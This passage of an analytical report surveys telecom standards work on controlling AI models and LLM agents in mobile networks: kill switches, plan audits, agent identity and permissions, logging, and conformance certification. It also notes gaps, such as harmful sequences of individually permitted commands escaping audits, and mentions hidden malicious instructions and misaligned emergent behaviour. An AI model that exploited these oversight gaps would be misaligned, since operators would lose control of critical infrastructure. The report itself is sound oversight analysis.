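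Patents give companies reasons both to put a method in a specification and to keep it out. A company may want its patented method included, because every supplier would then need a licence. But ETSI expects patent holders to offer licences on fair and reasonable terms, and the company's rivals can read the method. An algorithm left out of the specification can remain a trade secret. Companies also seek patents on the messages themselves. *METHOD AND SYSTEM FOR CONFLICT MANAGEMENT IN WIRELESS COMMUNICATION SYSTEM*, a filing by Gautam, covers a way of notifying one management system that another has found a conflict in an intent. Patents therefore probably explain less than competition does.

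Engineers also have good technical reasons to leave algorithms unspecified. TS 28.105 gives the example of one model trained for a city business district, where people move no faster than 30 km/h, and another for the countryside. No single algorithm is likely to be best in both places, and one that 3GPP wrote into a release could be out of date before suppliers had built it. Xin and Kim complain that the NWDAF design is already too rigid, because adding new AI functions or algorithms takes a lot of standards work.

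These are sound reasons for not standardising an algorithm, but they don't rule out limits on its results. 3GPP already caps the power that a base station may leak into neighbouring frequencies, however the supplier designs the transmitter. It could in principle require any energy-saving function to preserve a minimum level of coverage, whatever model it uses. Such a rule would be harder to write and test, because engineers can measure leakage in a laboratory, while coverage depends on hills, buildings and neighbouring cells. Members would also have to agree on the minimum. The published specifications mostly leave the choice of algorithm to the supplier and set no limits on its behaviour.

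### The provisions that do limit behaviour

TS 28.105 does contain several provisions that could restrict a model or help an operator to stop it. Few of them are fully mandatory.

| Provision | Purpose | Status in TS 28.105 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for loading | Stop a supplier's system from loading a new model on its own initiative unless it meets the operator's conditions | Mandatory to support; the operator sets the conditions |
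| On/off setting | Lets the operator deactivate a model's function | Recommended in the requirements, mandatory in the data model |
| Trial in an emulated network | Finds problems before live use | Recommended; companies may skip it |
| Minimum gain from an update | Blocks updates that improve too little | Optional |
| Staged activation | Starts a model in one area, then extends it | Optional |
| Finding harmful models | Identifies models that may be degrading the network | Recommended |
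| Limits on live learning | Cap the loss of service while a model experiments | Optional; the supplier's system chooses the fallback |
| Allowed output ranges | Keep a model's outputs within bounds | Mentioned, but with no setting to hold the ranges |

The loading conditions are the strictest of these. An operator can set one threshold for the new model's test score and another for the performance of the model already in use. The supplier's system may load the new model only when all the conditions are met, but the operator could set very low thresholds. The rule on updates is looser, and 3GPP words it inconsistently. In one clause, an update below the operator's minimum gain "shall not" go ahead, but in the definition of the same setting, it "should not".

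The on/off setting is stronger than the recommendation suggests, because any supplier that implements the standard data model has to include a setting that an authorised system can change from "activated" to "deactivated". 3GPP also describes how to fall back when a model performs badly, either by running the network without machine learning or by returning to an earlier model. But an operator has to know which model to switch off, and the ability to identify a harmful model is only recommended. A draft report by 3GPP (2025) has a section on whether its groups use "de-activation" consistently, so the term may need clarifying.

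Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has the weakest limits relative to its risks. TS 28.105 allows this learning in a live network as well as in a simulation. The operator can specify which equipment the experiments may affect and how much performance loss is tolerable, but support for all these settings is optional. If the loss exceeds the specified limit, the supplier's system determines the fallback. 3GPP also recommends letting the operator restrict the range of configurations the model may try, but the data model has no field for that range. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, treat monitoring during operation and a way to roll back changes as necessary for deploying learned controllers in real networks.

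Several of these provisions would do little to restrain a language-model agent. The loading conditions apply when a new model arrives, but an agent can behave differently with the same model if someone gives it another tool or rewords its goal. The test scores behind those conditions are also less informative to an operator about an agent than about a fixed model.

Output ranges would carry over to agents better. A cell that rejected any antenna setting below a safe minimum would do so whether the request came from a script, an xApp or an agent, and regardless of how the sender had arrived at it. Such a check would sit at an interface, where standards bodies have the most experience. It would stop some of the worst single commands, but not a harmful sequence of individually acceptable ones. 3GPP's TS 28.105 mentions allowed output ranges in one line, among the things an operator can configure,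 but provides no field for entering them.

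## What rules are standards bodies drafting for agents that plan and act?

Catching a harmful sequence of individually acceptable commands requires examining the agent's whole plan before it acts. 3GPP is considering such a check in TR 23.801-01, its study of the 6G architecture. ITU-T, ETSI, TM Forum and the IETF are working on how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and obtain permission. Most of this work still consists of drafts, studies and guides.

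### Two designs for agents in the 6G core

In a 6G system, an agent could run on a phone, inside the operator's network, or at an outside company that deals with the network. 3GPP's architecture group, SA2, is studying how agents might help run the core network and how the core should serve agents elsewhere. Shuang and Menghan, of ZTE and China Telecom, summarise the group's progress for the IETF in *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network* (2026). Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that the IETF has not endorsed.

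SA2 builds on requirements from SA1, which collected the AI requirements from its use cases in one clause of TR 22.870. By July 2026, SA1 had put six functional requirements into the working draft of the next document, TS 22.270, and was still revising them. SA2's members have proposed so many solutions that the main text of TR 23.801-01 only summarises them as variants, with the details in an annex.

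In one variant, the core contains a team of agents under the operator's control. A planner interprets each request and divides it into tasks for executor agents to carry out. Three intermediary functions control how these agents interact with phones and the ordinary core. An access function receives requests, a bridging function connects agents to ordinary network functions, and a governance function checks the agents' decisions.

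Suppose a subscriber asks for priority for video conferences during peak hours, an example from ETSI's *AI agents* (2026). In 3GPP's design, the request might go through these steps:

1. An agent on the phone sends the request to the access function, which checks that the sender is allowed to make it and passes it to the planner.
2. The planner works out which traffic belongs to video conferences and when the peak hours are, then writes a plan. It finds suitable agents and tools in a repository, where each tool's entry gives its name, purpose, inputs and outputs.
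3. The governance function audits the plan and turns the planner's decisions into fixed commands, such as standard service requests.
4. The planner assigns the tasks to executor agents, one of which asks for a higher priority for the calls.
5. The bridging function checks that this executor has permission and, if necessary, translates its request for the ordinary core function.
6. The Policy Control Function changes the quality settings, as it would after any other valid request. The planner follows the plan's progress while the governance function monitors the network.

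Shuang and Menghan describe the duties of each function but not a fixed order, so a final design might place the audit elsewhere.

Step 3 matters most for safety. Once the governance function has translated a decision, the core receives only commands that 3GPP has defined, so the language model is unpredictable only in which command it chooses. But an order to switch off the mountain cell would pass through the translation unchanged, and only the audit could stop it. Shuang and Menghan give no criterion for rejecting a plan. An audit based on fixed rules would need someone to write a rule about isolated roads, while one that relied on another language model's judgement would also be unpredictable.

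The intermediaries may also run alongside the agents or inside ordinary network functions. An operator could therefore buy the planner and its auditor from one supplier as a single product. Similarly, 3GPP already lets the system that trained a model also test that model.

SA2 is also comparing three ways for agents to use the core network. Agents could start existing 3GPP procedures, use those procedures packaged as tools, or combine tools and services into new procedures as they go. The first option limits agents to sequences engineers have already specified. The last would help most with unusual requests, but it gives an agent the most freedom to combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence.

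The other main variant adds a separate AI domain on top of the ordinary core, which stays largely unchanged. Requests from phones and outside companies arrive at one entry point, and functions inside the domain interpret them. Translators then call ordinary functions such as the Session Management Function. In an emergency, an operator could presumably shut off the translators and keep carrying calls. But security and policy enforcement are inside the AI domain with the agents, and Shuang and Menghan mention no separate function for auditing plans.

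An ETSI group goes further in GR ENI 051, a report on what it calls the AI-Core. Ray Forbes, an ETSI committee vice-chair, writes in ETSI's magazine that agents would by themselves design, create, run, update and remove customised networks, and would improve through reinforcement learning. He admits that the randomness of language models creates operational risks for critical infrastructure, but describes no way of checking the agents' plans. He also promises faster and more precise responses than any rule-based system, but gives no measurements. GR ENI 051 is a group report, so it sets out a concept and doesn't oblige anyone to build it.

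### Establishing who an agent is

ITU-T's security group, Study Group 17, has the largest programme on agents. Its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI*, a letter to the IETF dated 26 June 2026, lists 25 work items, 17 of them created at one plenary earlier that month. Judging by their titles and scopes, six of the 25 are mainly about identity.

Login systems were designed for people, devices and ordinary applications, and agents don't fit these categories well. An agent may act for a customer, hand part of the job to another company's agent, and shut down before anyone asks who was responsible. One of the six drafts therefore defines a record that links an agent to its controller, its model and the policies that apply to it. Another, called ATHENA, covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement, including what happens when it delegates work.

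The June plenary approved none of the texts specifically about agents. The closest was X.sr-AI, which covers security requirements for AI systems in general. The group judged it ready for consultation with member states. The group planned online plenaries for 7 October and 9 December 2026 and a full meeting in Geneva from 20 to 29 January 2027. By early December, there was no public sign that it had approved an agent text.

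In July, ITU (2026) also launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents. Like other focus groups, it prepares material for a study group, in this case Study Group 17, and doesn't issue standards itself. It is open to anyone with relevant expertise, including specialists in law and policy. Its planned outputs include definitions, trust frameworks, and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. The group is due to meet for the first time in Paris in November 2026.

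The IETF has taken on a narrower job. In October 2026, it approved *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter of a working group with the same name, or DAWN. The group will specify how a program finds an agent and learns basic public facts about it, such as its type, address and protocol. For example, a hotel's booking system could use this to find an airline's agent. The group will protect those facts against tampering, but it won't work on managing agents' identities or judging whether to trust them.

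Participants disagreed about where to draw that line. At the IETF's July session on DAWN, one speaker argued that it was logical for the group to define trust before discovery. Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF's steering group, blocked an earlier draft of the charter on 31 August, asking what its limits on scope ruled out.

Identity is a natural place for these bodies to start, because permissions and logs depend on knowing which agent is acting. ITU-T also already maintains X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use.

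### Permissions and messages

A permission rule determines which tools an agent may use and what it may do with them. ITU-T Study Group 17 has one item on how agents call on other agents and tools, and another on software interfaces to AI services. According to the group, the second covers "combination control" as well as individual permissions. If members develop that idea, it could address actions that are each permitted but harmful in combination.

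The NGMN Alliance wants operators to give an agent access just before a task and have that access expire automatically afterwards. TM Forum has published two security guides, GB1087 on interactions between agents and IG1463 on agents in autonomous networks. According to the alliance, IG1463 lists several risks, and GB1087 acknowledges that important safeguards are still missing.

Several groups are working on the messages that agents exchange. In its *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026), GSMA explains that operators might need a special protocol because telecom agents control physical equipment under strict limits on timing and safety, and several usually have to work together. GSMA therefore wants messages to express goals, constraints and actions in a form that every agent interprets the same way. If one agent reports that a cell is "available", for example,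 another must know whether this means switched on or able to take more traffic. GSMA sets out requirements for such a protocol, but not a specification that a supplier could build to.

TM Forum has gone further with A2A-T, a telecom extension of A2A, a general-purpose protocol that lets agents exchange tasks. The NGMN Alliance calls A2A-T promising but warns that another variant of A2A might be controversial. 3GPP's protocol group, CT3, is also comparing candidate protocols, although SA2 hasn't settled the architecture they would serve. According to Shuang and Menghan, 3GPP will not consider existing open-source protocols directly, because a mobile network has stricter stability and compatibility requirements. They say it would rather reuse protocols from the IETF.

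The IETF had no suitable protocol to offer in July 2026. In March, it had held a session to compare the various efforts. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes that session as a coordination exercise that was not meant to form a working group. At the July meeting in Vienna, one session explored gateways that would let agents work together, again without trying to form a group. Another considered a proposed working group called agentproto, which would design long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools.

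IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record several shows of hands, none of them binding:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
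| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people wanted a group, but few accepted its proposed scope. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build the protocol (last two rows), which should worry a body whose motto includes "running code". A co-chair compiled the draft minutes with an AI agent, and speakers' names and affiliations still needed checking.

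The IETF had not chartered agentproto by that meeting. DAWN's October charter lists it as a group to coordinate with, so the leadership apparently expected it to go ahead. 3GPP's protocol work, due in December 2028, may depend on an IETF protocol that nobody has written yet.

The proposed group would leave permissions to other IETF groups, mainly the one for OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give an application limited access to an account. Kathleen Moriarty, a participant, noted that people had already found OAuth a poor fit for agents. Stephen Farrell said agents would need to pass along very complicated permission information, and nobody had shown how to handle it safely. If a planner passes work to one agent and that agent passes part of it to another, the last agent needs enough authority to do its part, but not all of the planner's authority.

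### Logs and ways to stop an agent

Investigators can use a log to see what an agent did and under whose authority. Study Group 17 is drafting an "accountability manifest", a cryptographically protected declaration that ties an agent's identity to its stated purpose and limits. An investigator could compare the manifest with the agent's actions, including work it delegated to other agents. An audit trail from 3GPP's governance function could be used in a similar way inside one operator's core network.

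Even with such records, it can be unclear who is responsible. At the IETF session, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, and asked which building block would identify an agent's long-term owner. If an outside contractor's agent changes a setting in March and the fault appears in June, the operator might not be able to work out whom to call from a log with an expired credential.

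Human override has received less attention. None of Study Group 17's 25 items is mainly about it, though ITU says its focus group will work on preserving meaningful human control over tasks such as running critical infrastructure. The most detailed requirements come from the NGMN Alliance, which isn't a standards body. It wants engineers to have dashboards, fallback modes and a kill switch that also trips automatically when an agent breaches a limit, such as a minimum level of service.

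The alliance adds that when somebody uses the switch, an agent should shut down in an orderly way that protects the live network and saves its logs, and must not simply stop. An agent that stopped after moving traffic off one cell but before raising capacity on the next could cause an outage.

Stopping several agents at once is harder. Supporters of agentproto gave the example of a traveller who tells an agent to cancel the hotel for a business trip but keep the flight, when other companies' agents are already handling both bookings. The cancellation has to reach the right agents without affecting the others. In a network, an engineer might want to stop one repair while other agents continue to restore emergency calls. The supporters argued that common web protocols don't handle this well. HTTP treats each request separately, and WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, has no built-in way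 to end only part of an exchange. Another participant, Pamela Dingle, warned that revoking a session is much harder than starting one, especially if the agent is no longer reachable.

A technical standard could therefore do a lot to support human override by defining a stop message that every agent must accept, a deadline for obeying it, and a safe state to return to. A tester could check whether an agent meets each of these requirements.

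### Rules about behaviour

Most of Study Group 17's remaining items concern protection against attack. One is a report on weaknesses in OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, including exposure to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Only XSTR.magAI-behavior is mainly about harmful behaviour that may arise without an attacker. It covers "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours" in single agents and groups of agents. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its operator intended.

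According to ITU-T Study Group 17, the item draws on evidence from the system cards of frontier models, which are reports by AI developers on how they tested a model and any bad behaviour they found. System cards are a sensible source because these developers have studied such behaviour more closely than telecom companies have. But they describe how a model behaves in the developer's own tests, before an operator adds other tools, goals and neighbouring agents.

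The item also uses a mathematical link between an agent with several goals and a group of people voting. Each goal ranks the options, as a voter would. Suppose an agent must decide at night whether to switch a cell off, halve its power or leave it at full power:

| Goal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save energy | Off | Half power | Full power |
| Limit interference but keep coverage | Half power | Full power | Off |
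| Avoid dropped calls | Full power | Off | Half power |

Half power is worst for dropped calls here because phones at the edge of the weakened cell keep disconnecting and reconnecting. Switching the cell off is better than half power on two of the three goals, half power is better than full power on two, and full power is better than off on two. Whichever option the agent picks, another would be better on most of its goals.

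The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. An operator can avoid this problem by giving each goal a numerical weight, but somebody then has to decide how many dropped calls a unit of electricity is worth. A standard could require operators to record those weights and test their effects, but it couldn't establish which weights are right.

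XSTR.magAI-behavior will probably have limited force. The prefix XSTR marks a technical report, which carries less weight than an ITU-T Recommendation. Members created the item only in June 2026, and there was no public sign of a finished text by early December.

An authorised tool can still become unreliable. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of one supplier's tool that recommends antenna tilt and transmit power to another supplier's agent. After a faulty update, the tool's recommendations drift outside the approved range. Its supplier notices and restricts the tool in its own systems, but 3GPP's management model has no way to record that the tool has become less trustworthy, so the other supplier's agent keeps following its recommendations.

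The three Ericsson engineers propose a shared record of each tool's trust state, with automatic notices to other suppliers when that state changes. A restricted tool could return to full trust only after a period of monitoring. The operator could also trace which services the tool had influenced while it was faulty. Without a shared format, every pair of suppliers would need its own arrangement, so five suppliers would need ten arrangements, compared with five implementations of a common standard.

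Sharma and colleagues have so far evaluated the idea only in simulation, and 3GPP hasn't adopted it. The proposal also depends on somebody noticing the bad behaviour. Still, it shows how a standard can help address bad behaviour without defining every good decision, by making sure that one company's warning reaches the others.

The IETF proposal excluded agents' "behavioral security" from agentproto's scope. Altanai Bisht objected at the Vienna session that the protocol should at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, expected the OAuth group to handle rules about what an agent is allowed to do. Those rules would not cover bad behaviour within an agent's permissions.

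### What operators think is missing

Sorted by what they control, the drafts are most numerous for identity and messages, and thinnest for human override and behaviour.

| What the rules control | Main work under way | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Six ITU-T items, ITU's focus group | Many drafts, none approved |
| Permission | ITU-T items, 3GPP's access and bridging functions, the IETF's OAuth group | Fairly broad, but delegation between agents is unsolved |
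| Messages | TM Forum's A2A-T, 3GPP's protocol study, the IETF's agentproto proposal | Broad, with overlapping efforts |
| Logging | ITU-T's accountability manifest, 3GPP's governance function | Partial, with long-term responsibility unclear |
| Human override | NGMN Alliance requirements, ITU's focus group | Thin |
| Behaviour | XSTR.magAI-behavior, 3GPP's plan audit | Thin, with no agreed limits |

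The NGMN Alliance reached a similar view after comparing the work of standards bodies and open-source projects with what operators need. Its August 2026 report lists twelve gaps, the first of which is fragmentation. TM Forum and two Linux Foundation projects, for example, may all be developing separate ways for agents to describe their skills and interpret intents. The alliance also found no common framework for managing the identity, permissions and safe operation of agents that work across different parts of the network.

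Agents may also misinterpret each other's data. The alliance notes that 3GPP's and TM Forum's information models can differ in naming and scope, and that suppliers also have private formats. Two agents could exchange valid messages and still identify different equipment as failed. One might then move traffic onto a link that the other is about to switch off.

Existing frameworks also give little guidance on how an engineer should receive a request for help from an agent, check its decision or overrule it while the network is running. The alliance found no detailed framework for governing an agent throughout its life, from testing and approval to updates and continuous checks. It also noted a lack of guidance on how many agents a network needs and how to control the cost of running their language models.

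Operators benefit from common interfaces, so the alliance's emphasis on fragmentation is unsurprising. In an appendix, the alliance calls the gaps "potential or perceived", says the survey is neither exhaustive nor definitive, and accepts that other organisations may already have resolved some of the gaps or be working on them.

Study Group 17's June items address identity and trust between companies, and the IETF has chartered DAWN since the alliance published its report. The gap between engineers and agents looks harder to close, because it concerns working practices as well as messages. According to the alliance, TM Forum has begun to define new roles and procedures for staff, but other bodies have not. Each operator may therefore create its own, and an engineer who changes employer might have to respond differently to the same alert from an agent.

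## What does a conformance or interoperability certificate prove?

Most rules for agents are still drafts, so laboratories cannot yet test products against them. But they have tested phones and network equipment for decades, and certifying agents would probably involve the same method. ETSI's *Advanced Testing Methods (ATM)* (1993), a vocabulary of testing terms, defines a certificate of conformity as a document indicating "adequate confidence" that an identified product meets a specific standard. The value of that confidence depends on what the standard requires, which tests the laboratory ran, and whether the product has changed since.

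### From a requirement to a verdict

The method comes from ISO/IEC 9646, an international standard from the early 1990s. ITU-T still lists its own version, X.290 (ITU-T, 1995), as in force, and 3GPP's phone tests follow the same approach.

The on/off setting for models in 3GPP's TS 28.105 can serve as an example. A laboratory could test it as follows:

1. The supplier completes an implementation conformance statement, a questionnaire about which features its product has. The laboratory checks the answers for missing mandatory features. It will test the mandatory features and any options the supplier claims to support, but not the options the supplier says it left out.
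2. The supplier adds practical details, such as network addresses, that the laboratory needs to run the tests.
3. The test's authors write a test purpose for the requirement. Here, it is to check that an active function becomes inactive on request.
4. They turn the purpose into a scripted test case, which sets the starting state, the messages to send, and the verdict for each possible response.
5. The laboratory runs the script on its own equipment and keeps a log.
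6. The laboratory gives a verdict. A pass means that the log contains evidence of conformance to the requirement and that every message was valid. A fail means that the product broke the requirement or sent an invalid message. The verdict is inconclusive if the log supports neither, perhaps because the connection dropped before the reply arrived.

A pass would show only that the off switch worked during the test, because the test purpose doesn't cover whether the network recovers from changes the model had already made.

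### A formal definition of conformance

The computer scientist Jan Tretmans defined conformance mathematically in *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems* (1996). He describes a product as a set of states, with messages that move it from one state to another. The tester controls the inputs, which the product can never refuse, and the product controls the outputs. Silence also counts as an output, so a tester can fail a product that should have replied but didn't.

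The rule, known as input-output conformance or ioco, is that after any sequence of messages in the specification, the product may do only what the specification permits at that point. Tretmans (2014) writes it like this:

i ioco s  ⇔  for every σ in Straces(s), out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

Here *i* is the product, *s* is the specification, and σ is a sequence of messages and silences that the specification describes. The expression *out* means the set of outputs that could come next, and ⊆ means "is contained in".

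Suppose a specification for an off switch has two rules. After an off request, the device must reply "done" or "error". After "done", it must send nothing more to the radio until someone switches the model on again. Two suppliers submit devices:

| Messages so far | Permitted next | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off request | "Done" or "error" | "Done" | "Done" |
| Off request, then "done" | Silence | Silence | Silence, or a power change left in its queue |

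Device A conforms because every output it can produce is in the permitted set, but device B does not because it can change the power after "done", which is outside that set. An engineer who switched off device B's model during an outage might see the cell's power change again a moment later.

A laboratory could easily miss this fault, since device B behaves exactly like device A whenever its queue is empty. Under Tretmans's definition, a product passes a test case only if every possible run ends in a pass, and checking this could in theory take infinitely many runs. A set of tests that every conforming product passes and every other product fails would also be infinitely large in almost all practical cases. Laboratories therefore have to settle for "sound" tests, in which a fail proves a fault but a pass does not prove there are none. They must also decide how long to wait before counting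 a device as silent, a problem that *Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones, 2025) models with time-outs.

A device that answered "error" to every off request would conform too, even though its switch never worked. In Tretmans's example, a candy machine that supplies only liquorice conforms to a specification that permits liquorice or chocolate. The specification for the switch would have to define when "error" is acceptable to exclude such a device. Tretmans's 1996 version of the rule also deliberately lets a product react in any way to inputs the specification doesn't cover. If the specification describes only one press of the candy machine's button, the machine may do anything after a second press.

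The same reasoning applies to an agent if its commands are treated as the outputs. The order to switch off the mountain cell conforms only if the specification permits it at that point. The specification could exclude "switch off" from the permitted outputs whenever the agent has received a report that no other cell covers the area. A laboratory could then send that report and fail any agent that still switched the cell off. Conformance testing can therefore cover decisions as well as message formats, if members agree which decisions are wrong and the agent receives the relevant facts through inputs the tester controls.

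### Who runs the schemes, and who pays

A phone maker usually needs approval from the Global Certification Forum (GCF), which operators and manufacturers run together, or from PTCRB, which North American operators founded. CTIA Certification, part of the American wireless industry's trade association, administers PTCRB. Both schemes draw mainly on 3GPP's test specifications. The tests check, among other things, whether a phone registers correctly, moves between cells without losing a call, and keeps its transmissions within limits. GCF also requires field trials on live networks. The manufacturer pays for the testing, and many operators will not sell a phone without one of these certificates.

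Base stations have no equivalent worldwide certificate. In its principles for Open RAN certification, GCOT, a coalition of governments that includes Britain, Canada and the United States, lists TS 38.141 as 3GPP's conformance tests for 5G base stations. One of these tests measures how much power a base station leaks into neighbouring frequencies. 3GPP writes the tests but issues no certificates, so the supplier tests its own equipment or hires a laboratory. Customers and regulators then decide what evidence to accept.

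GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) assesses the supplier as well as the product. Independent auditors examine how the company develops and maintains its equipment, including how it handles newly discovered vulnerabilities. An accredited laboratory then tests a product against 3GPP's Security Assurance Specifications (SCAS). These tests include scanning for open ports and sending malformed messages to see whether the equipment crashes. The supplier pays for both the audit and the laboratory tests.

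An audit of the supplier's process can cover things a product test cannot, such as whether the company will still fix faults in two years. This makes NESAS the most promising of these schemes as a model for agents, which change often after release. But NESAS is a security scheme. A product could pass every test in 3GPP's SCAS for the Network Data Analytics Function, the core network's prediction service, and still make poor predictions.

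| Scheme | Who runs it | Who usually pays | Who can withdraw the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCF | Operators and manufacturers | Device maker | GCF |
| PTCRB | North American operators, through CTIA Certification | Device maker | PTCRB |
| TS 38.141 tests | No central body | Base-station supplier | Nobody, as 3GPP issues no certificate |
| NESAS with SCAS | GSMA | Equipment supplier | Any national body that has issued a certificate based on it |
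| O-RAN certificates and badges | O-RAN ALLIANCE, through approved test centres | Mostly the supplier | Not stated in the alliance's 2023 overview |

In most of these schemes, the company seeking approval pays the laboratory that judges its product. A laboratory that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient, and independent accreditation is the usual protection against this. GCOT recommends accrediting Open RAN laboratories but says the criteria for evaluating them do not yet exist. It also wants governments to let industry run certification, although public bodies could help fund and scrutinise it.

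### O-RAN's certificate and two badges

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's scheme is the most relevant to AI in the radio network, because the alliance also specifies the controller that hosts xApps and rApps. The alliance's *Overview of Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC)* (2023) describes three awards. A certificate shows that one product passed the conformance tests for a particular interface. An interoperability badge shows that two products worked together across an interface, and both receive it. An end-to-end badge shows that a system met minimum requirements for functionality and security, and every product in the system receives it.

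The alliance has separate interoperability tests because two conforming products may still fail to work together. *O-RAN Testing* (2025), an O-RAN ALLIANCE paper by test companies, operators and suppliers, says the interfaces have too many possible configurations for conformance tests alone to guarantee interoperability. But an interoperability badge covers only the pair that the laboratory tested. A distributed unit that works with two radio units may still fail with a third. With five suppliers of radio units and five of distributed units, there are 25 pairs to test, before counting different software versions.

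Only Open Testing and Integration Centres (OTICs) can issue the awards, and only to companies that belong to the alliance. Any member or contributor that can show it is neutral between suppliers may apply to host a centre. An independent laboratory may charge every supplier on the same terms, while an operator's laboratory may test for free but invite only the operator's existing suppliers.

Each centre stores its own test reports. According to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Testing & Integration* page, operators that belong to the alliance can get a report on request, but anyone else needs permission from the centre and every supplier involved. The public catalogue lists companies, products and basic information about each award. A researcher investigating an outage could therefore learn that a base station had a certificate without being able to see how it performed in the tests.

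In April 2024, O-RAN ALLIANCE (2024) counted 23 certified solutions from 16 companies, with awards from five centres. The catalogue has since grown. SUTD's *O-RAN Global PlugFest Fall 2025* (2026) reports an end-to-end badge for G REIGNS and WNC in November 2025. Rakuten Symphony (2026) announced a conformance certificate and an interoperability badge in January, which gave it all three types of award. The number of centres rose from 11 in April 2023 to 21 in 2026, including Britain's Digital Catapult, which joined 20 existing centres, according to Computer Weekly. But operators can buy equipment without an award, and GCOT says certification can succeed only if buyers require it.

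The alliance's website promotes the programme as a chance to "test once and deploy many", but its 2023 overview warns operators not to assume that they can deploy a certified product without further testing. The warning is sensible because the centre tested the product with particular equipment and settings, and the operator will use others. A software update can also make the result out of date. GCOT says that suppliers may need to recertify a product after an update, especially a major one, and suggests basing that decision partly on risk.

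### When two laboratories test the same product

A certificate is useful internationally only if another laboratory would reach the same result. To test a radio unit, engineers connect it to an emulator that imitates a distributed unit (*Open6G OTIC*, 2024). The emulator sends packets that represent a known 5G signal, the radio unit turns them into radio waves, and an instrument measures the output over a cable or through the air. The engineers then reverse the process to test reception. They can also add a delay to imitate a long distance between the two units.

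In a study by I and colleagues, test centres in Singapore and Japan obtained consistent results in conformance tests on the same model of radio unit. *Consistent and Repeatable Testing of O-RAN Distributed Unit (O-DU) across Continents* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in Singapore and near Boston of a distributed unit from the supplier Synergy. The two centres agreed on a list of test cases, shared diagrams of their equipment and used matching versions of the test software.

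| Test | Boston area | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Five conformance cases | Three passes, two passes with notes | Three passes, two passes with notes |
| Peak download speed | 900 Mbit/s | 1,550 Mbit/s |
| Peak upload speed | 175 Mbit/s | 525 Mbit/s |

The conformance verdicts matched, but downloads were 1.7 times as fast in Singapore as in Boston, and uploads were three times as fast. The main cause was the server setup for the central unit, a part of the base station separate from the distributed unit. The Boston centre ran the central unit on an older server with different virtualisation software, and this setup dropped packets at high speed. Operators also choose their own servers, so a certified distributed unit could perform very differently in two networks.

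The agreement on conformance has limits too. Singapore had two months for testing and Boston only two weeks, so Boston skipped all the tests of the management interface, where many of the early failures had occurred. The two qualified passes also required judgement. In one, the device used a different name from the specification for the same clock state. In the other, engineers had to move the timing of some packets outside the standard profile before they arrived on time. Both laboratories counted this as a pass with a note, but a stricter laboratory might not have.

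Some early failures came from the test equipment. One emulator left mandatory fields blank, and another instrument's default clock identity prevented the device from synchronising. The emulator and the device could also use time scales 37 seconds apart, which made packets that arrived on time look late or early. The specification also contained an error that the alliance had not yet corrected. Ngo and colleagues say it often took a long time to convince the supplier that its device was at fault. A Synergy employee co-wrote the paper, so the account is unusually frank.

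They also observe that a device might pass a test just after a restart but would probably fail it after running for a long time, which is more worrying for safety. Under ISO/IEC 9646, a test is repeatable if the same product gets the same verdict under the same conditions. A laboratory can achieve this by restarting the device before each run, but an operator wants its base stations to run for months without a restart.

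Laboratories also do much of this work by hand. Engineers piece together the expected sequence of messages from several specifications and compare it with the messages they captured. *AI5GTest* (Ganiyu, Gajjar and Shah, 2025) describes a tool that does this with language models in less than an hour per test case, instead of several hours. A person approves the expected sequence before the tool checks a product against it. The evaluation covered 12 test cases on a working 5G testbed. Faster testing would make it cheaper to repeat tests after every update. But the tool looks for missing or misplaced messages, so it could confirm that a phone moved to another cell correctly without showing whether the phone should have moved.

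### Why a high autonomy level is not a safety certificate

TM Forum validates autonomy levels by reviewing an operator's evidence. The operator chooses a task, such as dealing with radio faults, and assesses whether people or the automated system carry out each part. The validation might look like certification for AI because it gives the system an official result.

Suppose two operators use agents to save energy overnight. Both agents choose which cells to switch off and then switch them off themselves. One checks for overlapping coverage first, and the other doesn't. Both could reach level 4, because the level depends on who makes the decision. If the second operator had an engineer approve each shutdown, its network would be safer but its level might fall.

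TM Forum also publishes measures of effectiveness, such as how quickly an operator repairs faults. These are useful, but a good average doesn't rule out a rare disaster. An agent that reduced typical repair times from an hour to ten minutes would score well even if it once cut off emergency calls across a region.

A maturity score helps an operator plan by showing which tasks still need people. It would be misleading for a regulator or insurer to treat level 4 as evidence that people were no longer needed.

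### Does any scheme test the decisions?

None of these schemes appears to certify the decisions of an rApp, an xApp or an agent. In April 2023, O-RAN certificates were available only for radio units and distributed units, including those combined with a central unit, and covered only the Open Fronthaul interface between them. By the end of 2024, the alliance had also published conformance tests for A1, R1 and E2, the interfaces that xApps and rApps depend on. These tests check the messages, but not whether a limit such as 32 channels is enough for the people using the cell.

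The alliance's end-to-end tests come closer. According to Ganiyu and colleagues, they also cover how the RAN Intelligent Controller improves energy efficiency and the movement of phones between cells. The alliance now also lists "use-case testing" in its programme. Such tests can reveal the effects of an app's decisions, for example if the network uses less electricity but calls start to drop. But the badge covers a whole system's minimum functionality and security, and performance testing is optional.

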